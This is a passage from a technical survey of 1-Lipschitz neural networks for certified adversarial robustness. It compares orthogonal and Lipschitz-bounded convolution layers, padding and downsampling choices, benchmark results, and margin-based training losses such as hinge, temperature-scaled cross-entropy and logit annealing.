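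Training the convolutions improves certified accuracy even under such tight constraints. When Li and colleagues froze the convolutions of their larger CIFAR-10 network at random orthogonal values and trained only the fully connected layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 58.26% to 27.47%.

The extra work in training comes from orthogonalisation, and it grows with the cube of the number of channels but doesn't depend on the image size. A training step took 0.138 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.120 seconds for reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation and more than three times as long as in an unconstrained network. Inference takes no extra work, because the result is an ordinary k by k kernel that can be computed once and stored.

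### The Cayley transform, one frequency at a time

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, orthogonalize the convolution's Fourier matrices instead of its kernel. A convolution with circular padding preserves length if its matrix for every frequency does, because the Fourier transform also preserves length when suitably scaled.

The Cayley transform produces such matrices from unconstrained ones. For a real square matrix B, set A = B − Bᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then

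Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is orthogonal. Transposing changes the sign of A, so

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, and after swapping them the product cancels to I. The inverse of I + A always exists because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary, so I + A never has an eigenvalue of zero. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and its columns are perpendicular with length 1.

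For a convolution, Trockman and Kolter compute the Fourier matrix W̃ at each frequency, replace Bᵀ in the formula with the conjugate transpose of B, and apply the Cayley transform. They then multiply the image's Fourier coefficients by the result and take the inverse Fourier transform. A layer with different numbers of input and output channels must be padded with zero channels. If it has fewer outputs than inputs, it is still 1-Lipschitz but no longer preserves every distance.

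The inverses take most of the time. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image needs 1,024 inverses of 64 by 64 matrices at each update. One can store the finished matrices for inference, but they don't correspond to a small kernel, because the inverse generally spreads even a 3 by 3 kernel of free parameters over the whole image. The network therefore keeps multiplying in the Fourier domain. For this layer, that takes about 4.2 million complex entries before any use of symmetry, compared with 36,864 weights for an ordinary 3 by 3 kernel.

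The Cayley layer can learn kernels of any width up to the image's, which BCOP can't. But the Cayley transform never produces a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, so the layer can't represent every orthogonal convolution either. Multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix of random signs lets the layer represent some of the missing convolutions, but Trockman and Kolter tried this and saw no improvement.

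### SOC: the exponential of a convolution

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, also start from a skew-symmetric operator, but apply the exponential instead of the Cayley transform. The method is known as SOC. For a matrix J,

exp(J) = I + J + J²/2! + J³/3! + …

If J is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(J) is exp(−J), which is also its inverse. So exp(J) is orthogonal.

Flipping a kernel M horizontally and vertically, and exchanging its input and output channels, gives a kernel flip(M) whose convolution is the transpose of the original. Singla and Feizi therefore build a skew-symmetric convolution by taking an unconstrained kernel M of odd width and using L = M − flip(M) as the kernel. They prove that every skew-symmetric convolution with a kernel of that size has this form. With one channel, the centre weight of L is 0 and every other weight is the negative of the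 one opposite it.

One example is the kernel with −0.71 to the left of the centre and 0.71 to the right. If a wave's phase advances by an angle a per pixel, this kernel multiplies the wave by 1.41 i sin a, so it erases a constant image and amplifies some stripes. The kernel's exponential multiplies the same wave by e^(1.41 i sin a), which has absolute value 1, so it shifts each wave without changing its amplitude.

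SOC never writes out the matrix J. It applies L to the image repeatedly and adds up

x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2! + L⋆L⋆L⋆x/3! + …

The exponential series has to be truncated, so the layer is only approximately orthogonal. With k terms, the error in spectral norm is at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!. Singla and Feizi keep ‖J‖ at or below 1.8, so 12 terms leave an error below 0.0000025. They argue that limiting ‖J‖ need not restrict the layer, because for every skew-symmetric J some skew-symmetric matrix with a norm of at most π has the same exponential. This only partly justifies their limit, because that matrix need not come from a small kernel and 1.8 is well below π.

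Each additional term requires another convolution, in both training and inference. Even so, Singla and Feizi report that SOC took 54.6% less time to train than BCOP on the LipConvnet-20 architecture, and that on CIFAR-10 its standard accuracy was 2.82 points higher and its certified accuracy 3.91 points higher. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) reduced the training time further by computing the gradient with respect to the weights with a single convolution, regardless of how many the forward pass uses.

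The finished SOC kernel can be stored for inference. Brau and colleagues write that it can't, but this is true only of the original code. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes that one can convolve L with itself instead of with the image, and so compute the exponential once as an explicit kernel. This saves only limited time, because convolution software works best with small kernels on large images, and twelve terms of the exponential series with a 3 by 3 filter give a kernel 23 pixels wide.

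### AOL: rescaling with a simple bound

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, don't make the operator orthogonal at all. Their layer, AOL, takes a free matrix P and multiplies each column i by

dᵢ = 1 / √(Σⱼ |(PᵀP)ᵢⱼ|).

The sum runs over row i of PᵀP, which holds the dot products of column i with every column, including itself. A column shrinks more if it is long or far from perpendicular to the others. (A column of zeros gets the factor 0.)

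The proof is short enough to follow in numbers. Let P have rows (3, 1) and (2, 0). Then PᵀP has rows (13, 3) and (3, 1), whose sums are 16 and 4, so d₁ = 1/4 and d₂ = 1/2. The rescaled matrix W has rows (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). For any input v = (v₁, v₂), let w₁ = v₁/4 and w₂ = v₂/2. Then Wv = Pw, and

‖Wv‖² = 13w₁² + 6w₁w₂ + w₂².

Because 2w₁w₂ is never more than w₁² + w₂², the middle term is at most 3w₁² + 3w₂². Therefore

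‖Wv‖² ≤ 16w₁² + 4w₂² = v₁² + v₂² = ‖v‖².

The layer never makes an input longer, so it is 1-Lipschitz. The general proof applies the same argument to every pair of columns, with absolute values to handle negative dot products.

The bound is exact in this example because W maps the vector (2, 1) to itself. The singular values of W are 1 and 0.25. Dividing P by its spectral norm would give 1 and about 0.15, so the rescaling shrinks the weaker direction less. In larger matrices, the dot products may have signs that no single vector can match all at once, and the largest singular value is then below 1.

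If the columns of P are perpendicular, PᵀP is diagonal and each column ends up with length 1, so W is orthogonal. Other matrices restrict the range of the layer's outputs, which makes large margins harder to reach. Prach and Lampert therefore expected training to favour nearly perpendicular columns, and they inspected a trained 3 by 3 convolution to check. Most of the dot products between different columns of its operator were close to 0, and most of the squared column lengths were close to 1. The term "almost-orthogonal" allows for exceptions, such as a few dot products in another trained network that were clearly not zero.

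Convolving the kernel with itself gives the dot products between columns of the convolution operator. AOL then uses one factor per input channel, computed from the sum of the absolute values of these products over all channels and shifts. For the averaging kernel the sum is 9, so the factor is 1/3, the same as dividing by the true norm with circular padding. The calculation doesn't depend on the image size and needs no iteration that could stop too early. It adds moderately to training time, more so for wide layers, but adds no time at inference because the rescaled kernel is stored. AOL also restricts the architecture least of the four constructions, since it works with zero or circular padding and with dilated kernels, whose weights have gaps between them.

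### Residual and reflector layers

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the convex potential layer, CPL, which computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

This is the residual layer that Murari and colleagues study, with the largest step they allow and W scaled to norm 1. It is therefore 1-Lipschitz for any W, provided that the value used for ‖W‖ is at least the true norm. In practice, this value comes from power iteration and can be slightly too low. Each layer runs two convolutions with the same kernel, during both training and inference.

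SLL, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layer, replaces the estimated norm with the AOL rescaling. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced it. The layer computes

x − 2 WᵀQ⁻²D² ReLU(Wx + b),

where Q is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers and D holds the AOL factors for the matrix WᵀQ⁻¹. The matrix WᵀQ⁻¹D then has norm at most 1 and takes the place of Wᵀ/‖W‖ in CPL, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz for the same reason. SLL avoids power iteration but still runs two convolutions.

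Block reflector layers, or BRO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2025, go back to exact orthogonality. Brau and colleagues give the formula as

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

The matrix P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ is a projector, of the same kind as in BCOP, onto the space spanned by the columns of θ. The layer multiplies a vector by I − 2P, which reverses the part of the vector in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since I − 2P is symmetric and its square is I − 4P + 4P = I, it is orthogonal. For a convolution, BRO applies the formula to each Fourier matrix, as the Cayley method does, but the matrix to invert is only as large as the number of columns of θ. That number must be smaller than the number of channels, because a square invertible θ would span the whole space and the formula would always give −I.

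### Padding

BCOP, Cayley and BRO layers need circular padding to preserve length. Li and colleagues give a simple argument that zero padding won't do for an orthogonal kernel wider than one pixel. Take a one-dimensional kernel with matrices A₋₁, A₀ and A₁. The operator's rows for an interior pixel have the right length only if

A₋₁A₋₁ᵀ + A₀A₀ᵀ + A₁A₁ᵀ = I.

At one end of the signal, A₋₁ multiplies the padding zeros, so A₀A₀ᵀ + A₁A₁ᵀ = I. At the other end, A₁ multiplies the zeros, so A₋₁A₋₁ᵀ + A₀A₀ᵀ = I. Adding these two conditions and subtracting the interior one gives A₀A₀ᵀ = I, so A₋₁ and A₁ must be zero.

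SOC nevertheless works with zero padding, which Singla and Feizi assume throughout. The argument above doesn't apply because SOC pads with fresh zeros before each of its repeated convolutions, so near the border the whole sequence is not equivalent to one wide kernel with zero padding. A layer that stores the SOC kernel explicitly and applies it with zero padding does reduce the norm of some inputs at the border. It remains 1-Lipschitz apart from the truncation error, because its matrix is a submatrix of the circular convolution's matrix for a larger image.

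Circular padding puts the left edge of a photograph next to the right edge, which makes little visual sense. Trockman and Kolter expect this to matter little if the subject is usually in the middle of the photograph.

### Downsampling and pooling

An image classifier has to reduce the resolution, and ordinary networks do this with strided convolutions or pooling. A convolution with stride 2 keeps a quarter of the positions, so it can preserve all distances only if the number of channels at least quadruples. Average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. Doubling its output would raise the constant to 1, but differences within a block would still be lost.

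Li and colleagues, and later Trockman and Kolter, use invertible downsampling instead. It splits each channel into 2 by 2 blocks and sends the four pixels of each block to four separate channels, so a 32 by 32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16 by 16 image with 12. This only rearranges the image's 3,072 numbers, so the distance between any two images stays the same. A 2 by 2 convolution with stride 1 on the new image is equivalent to a 4 by 4 convolution with stride 2 on the original.

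Prach and Lampert begin their network with a version that uses 4 by 4 blocks, which gives an 8 by 8 image with 48 channels. At the end, they compute more outputs than there are classes and keep only the first ten. Dropping outputs can't increase the distance between two output vectors, so this step also keeps the network 1-Lipschitz.

Newer software supports strides directly. AOC, the scheme in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme*, merges a BCOP kernel and an orthogonalised reshaped kernel into one. *LipSSD* uses AOC for its single dilated layer, which reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation alone doesn't support.

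### Normalisation and skip connections

1-Lipschitz networks omit batch normalisation because dividing by a small standard deviation can stretch distances. *Orthogonium*, a library of 1-Lipschitz layers (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), replaces it with centring, which subtracts a running mean and leaves the variance unchanged. The mean is fixed after training, so subtracting it does not change distances.

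Li and colleagues removed normalisation and found they did not need it. Normalisation mainly keeps signals and gradients at a reasonable size during training, and orthogonal layers already do that.

They also removed skip connections, since x + f(x) can double a distance even if f is 1-Lipschitz. Halving the sum makes the layer 1-Lipschitz again, but then it rarely preserves the length of gradients. The average of two vectors of length at most 1 has length 1 only if they are equal, so to preserve every gradient's length, the Jacobian of f would have to be the identity, and f could only add a constant.

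*Orthogonium* provides several skip connections with a valid Lipschitz bound. One computes αx + (1 − α)f(x) with a learned α between 0 and 1, which has the same weakness as halving. Another splits the channels in half, applies f to one half and passes the other through unchanged. The squared distances in the two halves add up, so the result is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is, and it preserves gradients whenever f does. CPL and SLL include a skip connection in their formulas, and the first term of the SOC series is the input.

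### An equal-budget comparison

By 2023 there were many 1-Lipschitz layers but no fair way to choose among them, because each paper tested its own layer with its own architecture and training time. The paper that introduced CPL, for instance, compared it with SOC and Cayley networks but states that the layers were too different to share an architecture.

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), Prach, Brau and colleagues tested seven layers in the same convolutional network, with the same loss, optimiser and MaxMin activations. Six are described above, and the seventh, LOT, computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) for each Fourier matrix V with ten steps of Newton's method. They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so slower layers got fewer passes through the data. They built the network in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination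 of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay, and chose the one with the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on held-out training images.

The table gives the best certified accuracy at 36/255 that each layer reached at any size in 24 hours. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette has ten classes of larger ones.

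| Layer | Training time per epoch | Extra work at inference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | About 3 times that of an ordinary network | Repeated convolutions | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | Slightly longer than ordinary | A second convolution | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | Not reported |
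| SLL | Near ordinary for small networks | A second convolution | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | Near ordinary for small networks | None | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | Much longer | None | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

The choice of layer changed results by about five points on CIFAR-10. SOC led on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet, and CPL by a clear distance on Imagenette. Gaps of half a point mean little because the results don't include the spread over repeated runs. The largest networks usually did worse than medium-sized ones because they made fewer passes over the training data in the same time.

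Memory during training separated the layers more sharply than accuracy did. LOT and Cayley layers store matrices for every frequency, and the largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 gigabytes. BCOP also needed much more memory as the networks grew. SOC's needs rose more gently, in proportion to the number of convolutions per layer, which was five during training. (At inference the researchers used 12 terms.)

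Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it is accurate and has low computational requirements, SOC if time and memory are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP if inference has to be fast. However, one CPL network failed with numerical errors on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to sensitivity to the initial weights.

They also tried to explain the ranking. Layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the rest, and among the others, those that start training as the identity (AOL and LOT) did better than BCOP and Cayley. They suggest that MaxMin reduces the variance of the signal when it alternates with layers far from the identity. The pattern is only approximate, since SLL has a skip connection but only matched Cayley on CIFAR-100 and did worse than it on Tiny ImageNet.

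CPL did well even though its layers can shrink some directions, which orthogonal layers don't do. SLL and AOL layers can also shrink some directions, but Prach and colleagues saw no sign that vanishing gradients held any of the three back. BCOP and Cayley layers preserve gradients and finished near the bottom on CIFAR-10. Orthogonality was therefore not decisive in this architecture at a radius of 36/255. The experiment is weak evidence about larger radii, because the researchers tuned both the settings and the loss for that radius.

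The timings are now partly out of date. Boissin and colleagues report that AOC, which generalises BCOP, takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution when training on ImageNet with batches of 256. Better code explains some of the improvement. The large images and batches also help, because orthogonalising a kernel takes the same time whatever their size, and so takes up a smaller share of the training time. The comparison also predates AOC and BRO. Brau and colleagues, whose tutorial covers BRO, decline to rank the constructions and refer readers to the 2024 results.

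## How are 1-Lipschitz networks trained to give large certificates?

A 1-Lipschitz layer makes a certificate valid but not necessarily large, because with L fixed at 1, the certified radius depends only on the margins that the network learns. Brau and colleagues warn that certificates can be correct and still close to zero if training doesn't account for the margins. Cross-entropy always falls as a margin grows, but it can still distribute the margins badly.

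### Cross-entropy when the scores cannot grow

Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, it depends only on the margin M, which is negative if the network is wrong:

loss = T log(1 + exp(−M/T)).

The temperature T divides the scores before the conversion, and ordinary training sets it to 1. (The T in front only keeps losses at different temperatures on the same scale.)

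An unconstrained network that classifies every training image correctly can always lower this loss by scaling up its scores, which leaves the certified radii unchanged. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that the Lipschitz constant of such a network grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale up its scores, so its margins stay small. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, trained three networks with different losses and found no training image with a margin above 2. A margin of 0.2 is enough to certify the usual radius of 36/255. At T = 1, that margin gives the correct class a probability of only 0.55 and a loss of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for a margin of zero. The loss is therefore almost the same for an image with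 a useful certificate as for one on the decision boundary.

Suppose nine almost identical images of cats lie at a distance of 0.5 from one image of a dog. The gap between the two scores can change by at most √2 × 0.5 = 0.707 over that distance, so the margin of the cats and the margin of the dog add up to at most 0.707. The network can divide this sum in any way, even by making one margin negative, because it can add a constant to either score. Minimising the total loss over the ten images gives these margins:

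| Temperature | Margin of each cat | Margin of the dog | Certified radius of each cat | Certified radius of the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | −1.58 | 1.62 | None, misclassified |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

At T = 1, the best solution misclassifies the dog to give the cats far more margin than certification at the usual radii requires. With the same data and constraint but T = 0.1, the network classifies all ten images correctly and certifies them at 36/255.

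A temperature can also be too low. An image with a margin of 0.1 has a certified radius of only 0.07, but at T = 0.01, increasing that margin reduces the loss at a rate of just 0.00005 per unit of margin, compared with 0.5 at the decision boundary. The exact minimum would still have larger margins, but gradient descent may practically stop long before reaching it, leaving an accurate network with valid but tiny certificates.

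### Does the loss matter more than the constraint?

Béthune and colleagues argue that the default temperature is partly responsible for the low accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, which people wrongly blame on the Lipschitz constraint. The constraint excludes no decision boundary, because rescaling a network's scores preserves its predictions. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy on these labels, which it could only have memorised.

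They also describe what lies at the two ends of the trade-off. At a very high temperature, the two-class loss is approximately

T log 2 − M/2,

so minimising it amounts to maximising the average margin, with errors counted as negative margins. For a classifier with a single score and equally common classes, the solution is the best critic of a Wasserstein GAN. It has the largest average certificate, but it can be a very poor classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes that don't overlap at all, its error rate is arbitrarily close to one half.

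The opposite extreme is the signed distance function of the most accurate possible classifier. Its absolute value is the distance to that classifier's decision boundary, and its sign gives the class. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and each of its certificates is exactly as large as the smallest successful attack. No other classifier with the same accuracy has larger certificates. Nobody can construct this function directly, because the most accurate classifier is unknown.

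One experiment varied the settings of three losses while training small convolutional networks of 0.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. For each loss, settings that raised standard accuracy lowered robust accuracy. With well-chosen settings, a network reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

This is good evidence that the constraint alone doesn't force low accuracy, but it doesn't show that a network can combine such accuracy with large certificates, since the high accuracy came with reduced robustness. Dividing an ordinary network by its enormous Lipschitz constant would also preserve its accuracy, but its certificates would be useless. The architecture matters too, as the equal-budget comparison of layers showed. Most likely, the architecture determines which combinations of accuracy and robustness are available, and the loss selects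 one of them.

The temperature also affects how much data a network needs. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At low temperatures, the networks needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. The gap was small at high temperatures, but accuracy levelled off early because the networks underfitted.

### Hinge losses and offsets

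The hinge loss sets an explicit target for the margin:

loss = max(0, m − M).

Setting m = √2 ε targets a certified radius of ε when L = 1. The loss has a constant slope of 1 for images below this target and is flat for images above it. Li and colleagues trained their networks with this loss, as did Trockman and Kolter. Béthune and colleagues note that m needs tuning because it controls the same trade-off as the temperature.

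Serrurier and colleagues combined the hinge with the Wasserstein objective in a loss called HKR:

loss = −M + α max(0, m − M).

The HKR loss has slope 1 + α below the target margin and 1 above it, so increasing a margin always reduces the loss, but does so faster below the target. With α = 0, HKR maximises the average margin, and as α grows it approaches the hinge loss.

Cross-entropy can aim for a target margin as well. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced an offset, and Prach and Lampert added a temperature. Their loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score before dividing by T, so the network has to win by more than ξ before the correct class gets the highest probability. With two classes, this gives

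loss = T log(1 + exp((ξ − M)/T)).

As T approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss with m = ξ. At higher temperatures, the slope falls gradually around the target instead of dropping to zero at once. According to Brau and colleagues, a typical offset is √2 L ε, and a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers standard accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 results that Lai and colleagues collected fit this description. Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network, trained with their loss, had a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255, compared with 42.9% for LiResNet, a more recent residual network. But its standard accuracy was 71.6%, while LiResNet's was 81.0%. The networks also differ in layers and size, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

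### Logit annealing

Singla, Singla and Feizi tried to enlarge the margin M by subtracting γ max(M, 0) from ordinary cross-entropy, a method called certificate regularisation. Lai and colleagues object that its gradient jumps when an image crosses the decision boundary, and that it grows without limit as the correct class's probability p approaches 1. The gradient does jump, but it grows without limit only when taken with respect to p, which hardly changes once the margin is large. The network controls the margin, and with respect to the margin the added term's slope has constant magnitude γ for every correctly classified image. The method's weakness is that it pushes as hard to enlarge an ample margin as a very small one.

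Their alternative, the logit-annealing loss, is

loss = −T (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the correct class's probability after the same offset and temperature as above. With β = 0, this is Prach and Lampert's loss. A larger β reduces the loss on images for which p is already high, an idea that Lai and colleagues took from the focal loss. Their default settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

The table shows how fast each loss falls as the margin increases in the two-class case. Only the ratios within a column matter, because multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

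| Margin | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 | Hinge, m = 0.6 | Offset and temperature, ξ = 2, T = 0.75 | Logit annealing, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | Almost 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The gradient of cross-entropy at T = 0.1 has nearly vanished by a margin of 0.5, which is short of the 0.6 needed for a radius of 108/255. The loss with an offset of 2 still has a gradient that increases the margin throughout the range a 1-Lipschitz network is likely to reach. The gradient of logit annealing is almost constant up to a margin of about 0.5 and then fades.

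Lai and colleagues justify the fading by the limited capacity of 1-Lipschitz networks. They prove that if a family of networks has low complexity, its average margin loss on the training images can't be much lower than the error rate on new images. This is weak support, because the lower bound never exceeds the error rate and so doesn't limit the margins of correctly classified images. They estimate the complexity as the average norm of the images divided by the margin at which the loss reaches zero, which is too loose to be informative. A grey image with all 3,072 values at 0.5 has a norm of 27.7, so for a margin of 2 the estimate is about 14, but the loss never exceeds 1. A better reason is that nearby images of different classes have to share a fixed amount of margin, as in the example of the cats and the dog.

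The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. The table gives the change in percentage points when Lai and colleagues added logit annealing to a network and changed nothing else. BRONet is their network, built mainly from BRO layers, with medium (M) and large (L) versions for the CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
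|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LiResNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BRONet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet-L | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-L | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-M | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |

The gains are modest but consistent on the datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-10, the logit annealing loss improved certified accuracy at the smallest radius and reduced it at the largest, as one would expect if it reduces the margin of images that already have a large one. But when Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with additional generated images, the loss raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 1.1 points.

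### Free weights and a computed bound

A network can also learn large certificates without any constrained layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed this in 2018 with Lipschitz-margin training. At each update, their method computes an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant from the current weights. It then adds √2 L ε to every score except the correct one and applies cross-entropy. The correct class still has the highest score only if

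M > √2 L ε,

which is exactly the condition for a certificate at radius ε. The gradient also passes through the calculation of L, so training can satisfy the condition by raising the margin or by lowering the bound.

This loss is cross-entropy with an offset that changes with the weights, and it lets the scores grow. Once an image satisfies the condition, multiplying all scores by 10 also multiplies its surplus, M − √2 L ε, by 10, which lowers the loss without changing the radius. For an image that fails the condition, the same scaling raises the loss. Training therefore reaches a scale that balances the two cases, and the network in effect learns its own temperature. Training with this loss greatly increased the certified radii in the experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues described earlier.

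GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), puts the same condition into an extra class that means "abstain". As Brau and colleagues describe it, the score of this class is

F⊥ = highest score among the classes not predicted + √2 L ε.

Suppose the scores are 3, 0 and −1, the bound L is 10, and the target radius ε is 36/255. Then √2 L ε is 2.0, so the abstain class scores 2.0. The predicted class wins with 3, and the network certifies the image. If L were 20, the abstain class would score 4.0 and win, so the network would give no certificate. GloRo trains with plain cross-entropy on all the classes, including the abstain class. Since no training image has "abstain" as its label, the loss pushes the network towards predictions that are both correct and certified.

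EMMA, a later method by Hu and colleagues, adjusts the offset for each image according to the incorrect class closest to overtaking the correct one. Training therefore encourages a large radius against that class, rather than equally against all classes.

None of these methods limits any single layer. To certify an image, one computes a bound from the final weights and puts it into the usual formula. The certificate holds if that bound is at least the true constant, whatever the weights did during training. A gradient penalty fails this test because it supplies no such bound. (GloRo's published certifier also had flaws, but they concern how the program calculates its certificates and don't affect the principle.)

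Unconstrained layers can also perform about as well as constrained ones in practice. Lai and colleagues tested several kinds of convolution in the LiResNet architecture, using logit annealing and generated training images. On CIFAR-10, unconstrained convolutions with a penalty on their computed Lipschitz bound reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% at radius 36/255, compared with 78.2% for SOC and 78.3% for BRO. The test may favour the unconstrained layers somewhat, because LiResNet was designed around them. BRONet also leaves its first convolution unconstrained and controls its norm through the loss, because Lai and colleagues found that this flexibility helped.

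### Relaxing the last layer

The certificate margin/√2 treats the whole network as a 1-Lipschitz function, but a proof can exploit the fact that the last layer is linear. Let g(x) be the vector of features that a 1-Lipschitz body passes to the last layer, and let the score of class i be wᵢ · g(x) + bᵢ. The gap between the correct class t and a rival i is then

(wₜ − wᵢ) · g(x) + bₜ − bᵢ.

This is a dot product with wₜ − wᵢ plus a constant, so its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖. The prediction can't change within a distance of

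certified radius = minimum over all i ≠ t of (Fₜ − Fᵢ) / ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖.

The pairwise certificate divides the margin by the distance between the weight vectors wₜ and wᵢ. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, this distance is √2, which gives the usual formula. If they point in similar directions, the distance is smaller. For example, wₜ = (1, 0) and wᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) are 0.894 apart, and the matrix with these two rows has spectral norm 1.265. The general formula divides the margin by √2 × 1.265 = 1.789, so the pairwise certificate is exactly twice as large.

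The last layer therefore doesn't have to be orthogonal or even 1-Lipschitz. Singla, Singla and Feizi only scale each weight vector to length 1, a method called last-layer normalisation. The denominator is then at most 2, the value in Serrurier and colleagues' half-margin rule, and it is smaller unless the two vectors are exactly opposite. Lai and colleagues certify BRONet in this way. Their comparisons don't isolate the gain from the pairwise certificate, and neither do those in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, where the baseline already includes it.

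### A nonlinear head

*Improved techniques* replaces the last layer with a small network, or head, that has one hidden layer and no Lipschitz constraint. The certificate, called CRC-Lip, is a radius R around the feature vector g(x) within which the head's prediction stays the same. R is also a certified radius for the whole network, because the body is 1-Lipschitz, so moving the image by at most R moves the feature vector by at most R.

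The head still needs a certificate of its own. It uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, so its curvature is bounded. Let y₀ be the feature vector g(x), and let d(y) be the gap between the predicted class and a rival at a feature vector y. For a fixed number η, consider the minimum over y of

½ ‖y − y₀‖² + η d(y).

On the decision boundary d(y) is zero, so the expression there equals half the squared distance from y₀. Its minimum over all y is therefore at most half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point, which gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If η is small enough relative to the curvature of d, the expression is convex and a standard method can find its minimum. If the minimum lies on the boundary, the bound equals the true distance.

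In the paper, a more flexible head gave high standard accuracy but very small certified radii until the training changed in two ways. One was adversarial training of the head alone, which perturbs the feature vector instead of the image. The other was a penalty on the bound for the head's curvature.

The main results also include a new pooling layer, which outputs the distance of a pair of values from a learned curve. An appendix tests this layer separately, so networks that use the new pooling but have different heads can be compared. The number in each network's name is its approximate depth in convolutions, and certified accuracy is for CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255.

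| Network | Standard accuracy, linear head | Standard accuracy, nonlinear head | Certified accuracy, linear head | Certified accuracy, nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 77.5% | 79.4% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| LipConvnet-20 | 77.6% | 79.1% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| LipConvnet-40 | 70.2% | 78.4% | 54.2% | 65.5% |

Across eight depths, the nonlinear head and its training added between 3.2 and 11.3 points of certified accuracy. The pooling layer contributed little, changing certified accuracy by between −2.3 and +2.1 points compared with the baseline. The best certified accuracy across the eight depths rose by 3.9 points, which is a fairer measure of progress than the gain at depth 40, where the network with a linear head had deteriorated badly. The appendix doesn't separate the effect of the extra layer from those of the adversarial training and the curvature penalty. The gains in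 deep networks may be large because the unconstrained head can scale up its scores, so cross-entropy need no longer be computed from margins of a few tenths.

CRC-Lip requires a separate optimisation for each rival class, so it loses the advantage of computing a certificate from one forward pass. On CIFAR-100, these optimisations took so long that the paper checked only the ten highest-scoring classes. It reports gains of 2.5 to 11.6 points on that dataset over the same networks with a linear head. These figures aren't fully proven, because an unconstrained head could in principle let a class outside the top ten overtake the correct one within the stated radius.

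## How do provable and heuristic methods compare in experiments?

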